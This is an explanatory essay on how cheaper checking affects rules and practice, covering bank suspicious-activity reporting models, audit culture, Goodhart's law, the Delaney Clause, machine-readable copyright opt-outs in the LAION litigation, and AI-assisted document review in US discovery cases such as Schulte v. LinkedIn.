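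More surprisingly, the fine should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder and catches more of the cases that banks missed, so a bank expects to pay more under the same fine. In the example, raising ρh by half lowers both ends of the range by a third. Takáts concludes that raising fines under the Patriot Act, the American law passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, may have been intuitive but mistaken.

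The other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every additional report makes the others less informative, and the fee makes the bank take that into account. After the tenfold fall in the example, a fee of $28 on top of the $10 cost would stop the bank from reporting low signals under a $5 million fine. It would still report high signals, because failing to report one carries an expected fine of about $2,800. Charging banks for informing the police sounds perverse, and they would object to the expense, but Takáts points out that the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. The fee would still discourage excess reports, because each additional report would still cost the bank money.

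Both remedies require the regulator to know roughly how accurate the banks' signals are and what their reports cost. If AI keeps changing those numbers, the regulator has to keep adjusting the fine or the fee. Takáts advises an uncertain regulator to err towards lower fines, because a bank that reports nothing does less damage in the model than one that reports everything.

The evidence is mixed. Takáts found that American figures from around 2000 were consistent with the model. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections of Italian banks led them to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

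The model is also very simple. It has only one transaction, so there is no queue, and the government spends nothing on reading a report. All the harm comes from reports becoming less informative, so a real agency with a backlog could be worse off than the model implies. But the two-valued signal makes the collapse too sudden. Real suspicion comes in degrees, and a bank whose costs fell would probably start by adding its next most suspicious cases. Takáts extends the model to graded signals and finds that a fee is generally needed there too. Real regulators also don't fine banks a fixed amount for each missed transaction. Formally, they fine banks for lacking proper procedures, although Takáts says the practical test is whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious. The dollar figures above therefore help show which way the limits move, but are little help in deciding how large a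 real fine should be.

### Auditing as ritual

Takáts suspected that company accounts had the same problem, and cited a count showing that the average annual report Fortune 500 companies file with the US securities regulator grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. But all that growth came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the penalties for auditors, so those penalties cannot have caused it.

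In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offers a different explanation for the growth of checking, which he traces to political demands for accountability. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. The book's subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*, and a ritual can reassure people whether or not anyone learns anything from it. This is close to box-ticking, in which people run checks just to show that they ran them.

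In Power's account, an audit also changes the organisation being audited. Managers set up control systems and keep records so that an auditor has something to inspect. The auditor can then confirm that the systems exist and the records are complete without learning much about the quality of the work.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, looks to the audit trail, the routine of recording work so that somebody else can check it, to explain why this continues when so many people complain about it. Staff may know that the records are a crude picture of what they do. But by producing them repeatedly, they come to treat the records as the facts about their performance, and start keeping more of them than anyone requires.

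Lower fines would do little to slow this kind of growth. In Takáts's model, a bank stops filing useless reports once they cost more than they save. The managers and staff Power describes don't need to be threatened, because they have come to believe in the paperwork or at least to take it for granted. Power does not blame cheap technology for the audit explosion, but the expense of compiling an audit trail presumably limits how much an organisation produces. If so, software that compiles it automatically would raise that limit, and a fee per report might work better than a smaller fine.

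Power does not think all of this is harmful, because measurement can make a value visible enough for people to act on. Health economists promoted the idea of a cost of patient care, for instance, but hospitals could not work with it until accountants found a way to record it. A larger audit trail could therefore improve decisions in some organisations while distracting people in others.

In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) accepted that many of the original book's claims needed more empirical support, including evidence that the audit explosion was not just British. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up the further criticism that the book "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that it looked at places where auditing had grown and neglected those where it had not. Such a sample can show how paperwork displaces proof, but not how often that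 happens when checking gets cheaper.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law explains why even a good check can lose its value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, which is that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) fit this description well. When a bank reports only what it finds suspicious, its reports are regularly connected to crime, and in the example one in 12 concerns an illicit transaction. When the government puts enough pressure on the bank to report, that connection disappears and the figure falls to one in 100.

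The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers). Strathern was writing about audits of British universities. Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* points out that these audits focused less on students' education than on what the institution provided for it. A university could therefore raise its rating by improving what it provided, whether or not the education improved.

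Cheap checks can weaken evidence because the people under scrutiny can run them too. Suppose an automated test wrongly passes a bad product 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If attempts are expensive and the maker gets only one, a pass is fairly good evidence. A maker who can afford 50 attempts, changing something minor each time without fixing the product, has a 64% chance of at least one pass. The test is just as accurate, but a pass is now much weaker evidence unless the maker has to disclose the failures.

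### If reading becomes cheap as well

The most important assumption in Takáts's model is that the government learns only whether a report exists. Giving the government AI to read the reports would change that. If the AI could read a long file on every transaction and work out how suspicious each one was, the bank could report everything without burying the useful cases. In the example, AI that sorted the reports as accurately as the bank's own signal would bring catches back to about 4,500 per million transactions.

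If the reader were right 70% of the time instead of 90%, the government would catch far fewer illicit transactions, about 1,040. That is better than 600 but less than a quarter of what selective reporting achieves. Even a very good reader can only use what is in the file. If the bank leaves out something it knows about a customer, or if its software describes every customer in the same alarming language, the reader has no basis for sorting the reports. Banks might well choose the alarming language if regulators began to blame them for reports that had sounded too mild, and crying wolf would then happen in the wording of reports instead of in the decision to file them.

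AI might instead make investigations cheaper, which would lower k in the model. If k fell from $10,000 to $6,000, the government would catch about 1,000 illicit transactions per million even when the bank reported everything. But it would also catch more of the cases that a selective bank had missed, and the highest useful fine would fall from $13.3 million to about $8.0 million. So cheaper investigation makes a flood of reports less damaging but, if the fine stays the same, more likely.

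Checking can also lose its independence if machines write the evidence as well as read it. Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, argues that auditors have to use algorithms because the organisations they audit now run on them, and warns that the audit could become one more app attached to those organisations' own systems. The evidence would then no longer be independent of the people being audited. At the extreme, Power expects auditing to become "algorithmically self-referential", with a de-skilled human auditor looking after models that nobody fully understands. As with the bank's two monitors, a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. A government model that learned to identify suspicious activity from the banks' own reports could easily repeat the banks' mistakes.

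## The view that the wording of the rule decides

In Takáts's model, the bank starts reporting everything even though nobody has changed the law. People who take the third view would look first at what the law requires. They expect whoever does the checking to keep what cheaper verification saves, unless the law's wording refers to cost or technology, or someone with the power to rewrite the law does so.

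US federal rules, for example, limit arsenic in drinking water to 10 parts per billion, and a supplier that draws on rivers or lakes normally has to test for it once a year. If the price of a laboratory test fell from $40 to $4, the supplier could test every month for $48 a year. But no rule would require that, so it could keep testing once a year and save $36.

### Four kinds of rule

A cheaper test would have mattered more under a differently worded rule.

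| Kind of rule | Example | When checking gets cheaper or better |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | US drinking water may contain at most 0.010 milligrams of arsenic per litre | Nothing changes until somebody rewrites the number |
| Reasonable care | Californian businesses need "reasonable security procedures and practices" for personal information | Courts may expect more, one case at a time |
| State of the art | Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must identify copyright opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" | The duty grows as the technology improves |
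| Zero tolerance | No US food additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" | The rule tightens whenever a test finds something new |

The word "reasonable" lets a court apply something like Hand's formula, so cheaper security scans can increase what the law requires of a Californian company. But a court can rule only after a breach and a lawsuit, and many lawsuits settle before a judge decides what was reasonable. A company may therefore keep the savings for years before learning that it should have spent them on security.

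Under a "state of the art" rule, somebody still has to establish what the state of the art is, so the standard can rise more slowly than the wording suggests. The US Clean Water Act requires factories to control some pollutants with the "best available technology economically achievable", which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turns into numerical limits for each industry. If a better filter comes on the market, factories can go on meeting the old limits until the EPA revises them, so in practice much of this rule works like a fixed threshold. An automatability trigger also depends on an official's decision before it takes effect.

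### The Delaney Clause

Zero tolerance is the one kind of rule that seems to leave nothing for an official to decide. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe before selling them. Under one sentence of the law, known as the Delaney Clause after Representative James Delaney of New York, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The clause set no minimum amount.

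Scientists at the time assessed ingredients in parts per thousand or parts per million, according to CRIS (2021), an ingredient-safety centre at Michigan State University. By the mid-1980s, some methods could detect parts per quadrillion, a billionfold improvement on parts per million (Hutt 1985, *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation*). This was more an improvement in what chemists could detect at any price than a fall in the price of a given test, but the effect on a zero limit is the same.

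Better detection mattered most for substances that reached food in traces, such as chemicals from packaging and pesticide residues, because everyone already knew about the additives that manufacturers put in on purpose. Suppose a bottle leaves 3 parts per billion of a carcinogen in a drink. If chemists can detect nothing below one part per million, they find no carcinogen and the bottle stays on sale. Once they can detect one part per billion, they find an illegal additive, although the drink and the law haven't changed. Toxicologists, who knew of only a handful of carcinogens in 1958, also tightened the ban by discovering more.

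Hutt, a former chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thinks food law has normally developed this way. Governments have prohibited fraud, filth and unsafe substances in much the same terms for centuries, while chemists have learned to detect far more of them. An English law of 1266 against food "not wholesome for Man's Body" lasted almost 600 years. For much of that time inspectors had only their eyes, noses and tongues, so they caught gross contamination such as stones, charcoal and rotten fish.

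But detection improved unevenly. Hutt complained that chemists were in some respects no better at identifying adulterated fruit juice than they had been at the start of the century, and that their methods for judging decomposed fish had not improved since Roman times. A zero limit therefore became strictest where instruments had improved most, which was not necessarily where food was most dangerous.

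Pesticides caused the most trouble. Regulators set a tolerance, or maximum residue, for each pesticide on raw crops. A "flow-through" provision extended that approval to processed food as long as the residue there did not exceed the tolerance. Above that level, the residue legally became a food additive. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) traces the provision's history. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows gave the example of a pesticide permitted at 7 parts per million in an apple. If cooking concentrated it to 8 parts per million in apple sauce, and the pesticide was one of the 75 or more known to cause cancer, the limit for the sauce fell to zero.

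ACSH, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to repeal the clause, says in *Modernize the Food Safety Laws* that regulators mostly declined to enforce it to the letter for decades. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would permit residues whose cancer risk was negligible. Campaigners sued, and in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) a federal appeals court held that the clause did not allow that exception. Congress responded in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which passed the House without a dissenting vote. The act exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure.

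The ban tightened without a vote, as the third view predicts, and loosening it required one. But the tightening was less automatic than is usually said. Better instruments made more residues illegal on paper, and regulators ignored many of them until a court put a stop to this. Lawsuits over the clause recurred, and *The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause* (1996) mentions cases against agencies that had not followed it to the letter.

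Congress had already limited the clause more subtly in 1962, when it let farmers use carcinogenic drugs and additives in animal feed if inspectors found no residue in the meat "by methods of examination prescribed or approved by the Secretary". Under this wording the government chooses the test, so a more sensitive instrument changes nothing until officials approve it. The limit is still zero in name, but how strict it is depends on which test officials approve.

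The original clause still applies to food additives, and for almost 70 years its requirement has tightened without loosening. In 2018 the FDA withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings after activist groups petitioned, although it did not consider them a risk to public health at the levels people ate. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* reports that the flavour industry took the decision as a reason to revisit the whole provision.

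### What counts as "machine readable"

What a rule requires can change with technology even if the rule doesn't use a phrase like "state of the art". EU copyright law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. Under the German version of the law, a reservation for works on the internet counts only if it is in "machine-readable form". Owners commonly do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists what visiting software may collect. The question is whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms of use also counts now that AI can read it.

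In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit, built a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with their descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. To check that the descriptions matched the images, it downloaded them, including a preview of a picture by photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", and Kneschke sued LAION.

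In the ruling that Ohm cites, from September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case because a separate exception for scientific research covered LAION's download. Owners cannot opt out of that exception, so the result did not depend on whether ordinary language is machine readable. The court expressly left open whether the general exception also applied. *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), a Dutch commentary on the judgment, classes the court's discussion of reservations as *obiter dictum*, meaning remarks not needed for the result.

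In these remarks, the judges leaned towards accepting an opt-out written in ordinary language, and said that whether such an opt-out counts always depends on the technology available when somebody uses the work. They also thought it inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read an opt-out. This argument is about who should benefit when AI makes opt-outs easier to read. If only a coded signal counts, the companies that collect data benefit, and every website owner has to learn the code.

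Kneschke had shown only that suitable software existed in 2023, two years after the download. In December 2025 the higher regional court ruled on appeal that the general exception did cover LAION, because the agency's reservation had not been machine readable, according to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). The court also upheld the research exception. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Germany's highest civil court, explains that the reservation failed because the photographer had not demonstrated that a machine could read one in natural language in the second half of 2021.

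The two courts therefore agreed on more than their results suggest. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) points out that the appeal court also judged machine readability by the technology of the time, so it said little about a download in 2025. The court did add a stricter condition by requiring that software be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the protected content automatically.

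Reading the terms cheaply may not be enough to meet that condition. Suppose software visits 10 million websites and a language model reads the terms of each for a tenth of a cent. This costs $10,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But if the model misreads 1% of the terms, it gets 100,000 websites wrong. LAION argued on appeal that a reservation should count only if software can find, understand and classify it without the risk of mistakes. Neither people nor software can meet that standard, so the courts will probably have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

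An adviser to the EU's highest court has since considered the same question in a case against Google. *EuGH-Gutachten* (KIberblick, 2026) reports the adviser's view that terms of use could suffice if current crawlers (the software that collects web pages) reliably understand them. However, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats the questions about AI training as hypothetical and calls some of its views on them provisional. The LAION case may reach the same court. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported in September that Germany's highest civil court was poised to refer it, and *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

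The companies that have to obey the rule are helping to define it. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced plans to support a common signal for opting out of AI training (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal. If courts start to treat that signal as the normal way to opt out, they may have less reason to require anyone's software to read the terms of use.

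### When officials respond to cost anyway

Wording doesn't decide everything, since courts have applied the same term, "machine readable", and reached different results. Open Future contrasts two other rulings on the EU provision. A court in Amsterdam required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice. A Danish court accepted a ban in a policy on a public web page, which came close to treating anything online as machine readable. The wording left room for judges to disagree about who should do the work.

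Officials have also exercised discretion under rules that appear to allow none. In 1984 a federal appeals court let the FDA approve a dye containing traces of a carcinogen, because tests had not shown that the dye as a whole caused cancer. In 1990 the FDA banned another dye, Red No. 3, from cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats, but the agency did not ban it from food until 2025, after campaigners had petitioned. A version of the Delaney Clause for colourings applied throughout those 35 years.

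Fixed numerical limits can change too. The American limit on arsenic in drinking water was 50 parts per billion from 1942 until 2001, when the EPA reduced it to 10. The agency had concluded that 3 was technically feasible, but that the benefits didn't justify the cost. New evidence about cancer contributed more to the change than cheaper testing did, so the case is weak support for the idea that officials tighten standards when testing gets cheaper. It does show officials weighing costs when they revise a limit, as judges do under Hand's formula.

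Wording is therefore not the only influence, as the rival views hold, and often it may only delay a change. But the delay can be long, and if a rule takes 20 years to change, a company that saves $1 million a year on checking keeps $20 million. Wording also determines who has to act. Under a fixed limit, people who want more checking have to persuade an agency or a legislature, whereas the Delaney Clause put that burden on people who wanted less.

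The third view is least convincing where people check more than the rule requires, as American obstetricians did with fetal monitors. The supplier in the arsenic example can safely keep its $36 only because the rule also says how often to test. Many rules leave the amount of checking open, and some make cost a factor, as when American judges weigh the burden of producing evidence against the needs of a lawsuit.

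## Does cheaper document review widen what a litigant must produce?

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. A company that receives a demand must search its files and hand over whatever fits the request, even if it damages the company's case. It can hold back privileged material, such as confidential legal advice. Federal judges limit these demands by proportionality, the rule that the burden of producing evidence must fit the needs of the case. That burden includes the cost of searching, so if searching gets cheaper, a judge could reasonably order a party to search more.

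Most of that cost used to come from lawyers reading. RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012) examined what eight very large companies spent on producing electronic documents. Review typically took 73% of the money, processing 19% and collection 8%. RAND had cost data for only 57 cases, which the companies chose themselves, so the percentages may not hold for other litigants. Review cost so much because reading is slow. The fastest rate anyone claimed for unaided reading was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds per document.

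Suppose a company spends $1 million on producing documents, divided in these proportions, and software then cuts the cost of review by 90%. The total falls only to $343,000, because collecting and processing still cost $270,000. If every cost grows in line with the volume of data, the company could now search only about three times as many files for its original $1 million.

### How cost entered the rules

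In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an equities trader suing the bank for sex discrimination wanted emails that survived only on backup tapes. Whoever holds the documents usually pays to produce them, and Judge Shira Scheindlin would depart from that rule only for data that was hard to access. She first had UBS restore five tapes as a sample. When these contained relevant emails, she ordered UBS to restore the rest and made Zubulake pay a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching them. UBS paid the remainder, along with the full cost of having its own lawyers read the results.

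Federal rule-makers adopted a similar idea in 2006. Since then, a party has not had to search electronic sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", unless the other side shows good cause. This exemption depends on technology, because a source that is very expensive to search one year may be easy to search a few years later.

In 2015 the rule-makers made proportionality part of the definition of what a party can demand. Judges now consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The official note encourages courts and parties to use better search software as it becomes available. It describes this as a way to reduce the burden but leaves open who should benefit. A company could search the same files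 for less money, or a judge could decide that a wider search had become affordable.

Unlike the arsenic limit, the rule explicitly mentions cost, and a judge can require litigants to produce more without anyone rewriting it. People who think a rule's wording determines its effect should therefore expect this standard to rise.

### How lawyers train the software

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is software that sorts documents by relevance to a lawsuit so that lawyers don't have to read each one. An American court first approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012). Andrew Peck was a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles many pretrial disputes. Five women were suing an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search.

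MSL's lawyers began by reading a random sample of 2,399 documents and marking each one relevant or irrelevant. They added others chosen by judgement or found with keywords. The software used these examples, known as a seed set, to identify what the relevant documents had in common, and scored the remaining emails from 0 to 100. Over seven rounds, the lawyers were to check at least 500 documents at a time and feed their corrections back. They would then read another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had discarded, to see whether it had missed anything important. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers read during this process.

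The two sides had already agreed to use the software, and Peck had to decide how. MSL wanted to stop after reviewing and producing the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which it expected to cost $200,000, or $5 each. Peck refused to let MSL fix that cutoff in advance on cost alone, because proportionality also depends on results, and nobody yet knew how many important documents would score below the cutoff.

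### Measuring what a review missed

MSL's final sample was an elusion test. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Suppose a company has a million documents and its software flags 100,000 of them with a precision of 80%, so it has found 80,000 relevant documents. Its lawyers read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 900,000 and find 30 that are relevant. Elusion is therefore 1%, so the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents. The company has found 80,000 of about 89,000 relevant documents, which is a recall of about 90%.

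Because the test uses a sample, the true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.4%, which puts recall between about 86% and 93%. But at MSL's $5 a document, reading the sample would cost only $15,000, compared with $4.5 million for all 900,000 discarded documents.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If only 2% of a company's documents are relevant, a review that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 2% but a recall of zero. Elusion therefore needs to be reported together with the number of relevant documents the review found.

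The test also covers only the documents that reached the software. Companies often run keyword searches first to reduce the number of documents the software must sort. If those searches miss 30% of the relevant documents and the software finds 90% of the rest, the test would show 90% even though the company has found only 63% of the total.

### Did anybody test the lawyers?

Lawyers had relied on keywords and their own reading for decades without measuring recall, and the few researchers who did measure it found serious problems. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a system that lawyers were using to search about 40,000 documents while defending a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they were finding at least three quarters of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled the documents the searches had not returned and estimated that the lawyers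 were finding about 20% of the relevant ones. One reason was that people who had written about an accident often called it an "incident" or a "problem".

Reading every document doesn't guarantee a good result either. RAND describes an experiment in which seven teams of attorneys, with similar training and the same instructions, reviewed 28,000 documents in 12,000 groups. One team marked 23% of the groups relevant and another marked 54%. If the second team was right, the first had found at most 43% of the relevant groups. If the first team was right, at least 57% of what the second marked was irrelevant.

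In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack compared TAR with human review on five search tasks from a government-sponsored research exercise. TAR averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, against 59% and 32% for the human reviewers. The comparison favoured TAR somewhat, because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams in the exercise, one of them from Cormack's own university. The study was therefore good evidence that TAR could beat human review, but weaker evidence that it would do so when used by an ordinary law firm.

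So lawyers did hold software to a test that they had rarely applied to themselves. Peck objected to this in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), in a passage that the e-discovery company CloudNine quotes on its blog. Peck argued that holding TAR to a stricter standard than keywords or human reading would discourage parties from using it, because they would worry about spending more on arguments in court than they saved on review. By then, Peck considered a party's right to use TAR "black letter law", meaning it was settled.

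Courts could, however, have treated all review methods equally without dropping the test, by asking for an elusion sample in every case. The sample takes the same amount of reading whether software, keywords or lawyers produced the discard pile. Requiring it would have raised the standard of evidence without much expense, but courts mostly left the question to the parties. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes decisions as split on how much a party must reveal about its use of TAR.

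Peck set another limit in *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016). The plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR instead of keywords, and Peck agreed that TAR would probably work better. But he held that the city could choose how to search its own files, as long as its method was reasonable. He added that TAR might one day become so widespread that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but it had not yet. The city could therefore decline the better tool until most other litigants had adopted it, whereas a tugboat owner in Hand's court could be liable for lacking a radio that few other owners carried.

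### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Generative AI has since let lawyers review documents without training the software on examples. With Relativity aiR, a commercial review tool that uses a large language model, lawyers describe in a written prompt what counts as relevant, and the tool classifies each document and gives reasons. This raises the question of why a party should be allowed to leave most of its files unreviewed if the tool can review nearly all of them.

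The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* asked a federal court in California almost exactly this question. They are paying subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising the market for professional networking. On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave them a list of 25 search strings (combinations of keywords). It planned to run these on the files of 19 custodians, the employees whose documents the two sides had agreed to search, and have aiR review the results. This produced a set of 204,444 documents to review.

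When the plaintiffs asked for more details, LinkedIn told them that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on relevance, and that people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to make LinkedIn stop using the search strings, run aiR over all 19 custodians' files, and disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on 30 June.

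The plaintiffs had objected to filtering documents at all, but had not shown that these strings were too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) recounts that they had also raised no concerns when LinkedIn first disclosed the strings. Dropping the strings would also have been expensive. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so aiR would have had to process several terabytes to cover all 19. Beeler referred to "significant costs related to processing, hosting, and human review".

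Two of those three costs remain even if the AI's reading is free, as in the calculation based on RAND's figures. That makes the decision sensible on its facts, but it also limits what other courts can take from it. CDS's *Reality Check* (2026), a commentary from a company that sells such reviews, interprets the ruling to mean that cheaper and faster review does not expand what is reasonable. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* limits the ruling to these volumes and this evidence, so falling costs could still matter in another case. The narrower reading is better because Beeler didn't have to decide what a court should do when a party's search strings demonstrably miss many documents that an AI could find cheaply.

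Beeler gave two separate reasons for the ruling on the error figures. First, the parties' agreement on electronic documents required them only to disclose that they intended to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done so, since Beeler counted aiR as a form of TAR. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. Courts generally allow this only if there are signs of a specific deficiency in what a party has produced, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number 204,444.

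ComplexDiscovery points out that only the party with the documents can measure elusion, so the plaintiffs must find evidence of a gap in the production before they can see the figure most likely to reveal one. They can still look for missing replies in email threads, compare LinkedIn's documents with those from other sources, or challenge the search strings. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that Beeler considered asking for broader strings the proper course. Beeler gave the two sides 21 days to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree.

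The cost of checking does not explain this refusal. LinkedIn was already paying people to read samples from each category, and calculating an error rate from their work would have cost very little. The expensive part would probably have been the argument between the two sides over whether the rate was good enough. Peck had worried about the same expense in *Rio Tinto*, and cheaper verification does little to reduce it.

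The order does not bind other courts, or even other judges in the same district. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use of aiR, so Beeler had no need to rule on it, and it is fairer to say that an important change in practice went through unopposed.

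### What parties get by agreement

Two days after Beeler signed the order, another magistrate judge in the same district gave a requesting party more than Beeler had. In *FTC v. Uber*, Uber was using traditional TAR, and the Federal Trade Commission suspected that Uber's reviewers had trained it to recognise too little as relevant. The reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the initial seed set.

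A sample of 300 rejected documents is small, but it would reveal a big mistake. If 15% of the seed set was relevant and the reviewers had recognised only 10% of the set as relevant, about one in 18 of the documents they rejected would be relevant. The FTC could expect to find around 17 in its sample. If it found none, it could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected documents were relevant.

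The FTC also wanted Uber to raise its recall target from 75% to 85%, which is the closest any of these cases came to a direct request for a higher standard. Uber expected to produce about 156,000 documents. If those were 75% of the relevant ones, the higher target would have added about 21,000. Judge Hixson refused because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away, and he did not decide whether 85% would have been proportionate.

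Other parties have negotiated terms in advance. In February 2025, the two sides in *EEOC v. Tesla*, a discrimination case, submitted a proposed order (Northern District of California, *Second Stipulated Order Re*, 2025). If either side wanted to use technology-assisted review (TAR) or generative AI instead of attorneys to decide which documents were relevant, both would try to agree on the process and on a statistically sound way to measure recall. The producing party would have to disclose enough about its tools for the other side to negotiate properly. The proposal set no minimum for recall.

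*James v. Cerebras*, from early July 2026, went much further. Authors are suing an AI chip company for allegedly training its language models on pirated books. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the two sides' agreement requires any party that reviews documents with AI to disclose all its prompts and to send the other side any changes to them within three business days. That party must also read a random sample of the documents that the AI excluded, large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Both sides expect elusion, the share of excluded documents that are relevant, to be no higher than 3%.

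The federal rules did not require these terms. Twigger suggests in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that the lawyers wanted to avoid fighting over every detail later. Some of Cerebras's lawyers also represent OpenAI, which had lost most disputes over similar disclosures in its own copyright cases.

| Case | What the producing party reveals about its review | Where the duty comes from |
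|---|---|---|
| *Da Silva Moore* (2012) | Every non-privileged document read to train or check the software | Agreement |
| *EEOC v. Tesla* (2025) | Enough about its tools to negotiate a way of measuring recall | Proposed agreement |
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026) | That it is using TAR | Agreement; the judge refused to add error figures |
| *FTC v. Uber* (2026) | 300 documents that reviewers marked irrelevant | Court order |
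| *James v. Cerebras* (2026) | All prompts, along with recall, precision and elusion | Agreement |

The samples in *Cerebras* and *Uber* are no larger than those from 2012 and 2017, although review has become much cheaper since then. The terms in *Cerebras* look strict beside ordinary practice. Twigger explains that many TAR reviews accept a margin of five percentage points, and tightening this to two takes a sample about six times as large. That is roughly 2,400 documents, almost exactly what MSL agreed to read in 2012. The order in *Uber* also had a precedent, because a New York court required a sample of 300 documents in *Winfield v. City of New York* in 2017.

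*Cerebras* does require more in other ways. A party whose elusion is above 3% has to discuss the problem with the other side and take corrective measures. The parties will also have to test the documents that keyword searches leave behind, a kind of check that lawyers once reserved for software. The value of disclosing prompts is harder to assess. A prompt can reveal a definition of relevance that is too narrow, but a long log of small changes to prompts may only give the other side's lawyers more to read. The sample is better evidence of whether the AI found the documents.

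Much of the difference between *Schulte* and *Cerebras* comes from the wording of the parties' agreements. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the parties in *Cerebras* had promised each other nearly the same error figures that the plaintiffs could not get from LinkedIn. The LinkedIn agreement dated from 2023, and nobody had tried to amend it to cover generative AI. But wording does not explain everything. The federal rule on proportionality mentions cost, yet Beeler did not widen the search under it, partly because the rule leaves it to the plaintiffs to show what a wider search would gain.

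### Whether practice will raise expectations

CDS accepts that proportionality will shift as AI review becomes ordinary. It expects a gradual change, as parties realise they can get more done and begin to demand it. This resembles the doctrinal feedback that made extra medical tests routine and then compulsory. In *Hyles*, Peck thought TAR might eventually become obligatory in the same way.

There are already some signs that it does. Defence lawyers Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026), in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, report that prosecutors sometimes insist that a company apply generative AI before narrowing its files with search terms. LinkedIn's subscribers unsuccessfully asked for the same thing, but a company under criminal investigation has fewer procedural protections and more reason to cooperate. Better performance may also change what people consider acceptable.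 According to Twigger, courts have generally treated recall of 70% to 80% as defensible. CDS, which has a commercial interest in the result, finds that aiR usually achieves recall in the 90% range in CDS's own projects. If 100,000 documents are relevant, a review with 75% recall misses 25,000, while 90% recall misses 10,000. A judge who knew that the better result cost no more would have good reason to ask for it.

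But feedback should be much weaker in discovery than in medicine, because a company that searches harder than it has to must give its opponent the extra documents it finds. It will search slightly more than required to avoid a judge's punishment, but not much more. Any pressure for wider searches therefore has to come mainly from requesting parties, who can't easily see what they are missing.

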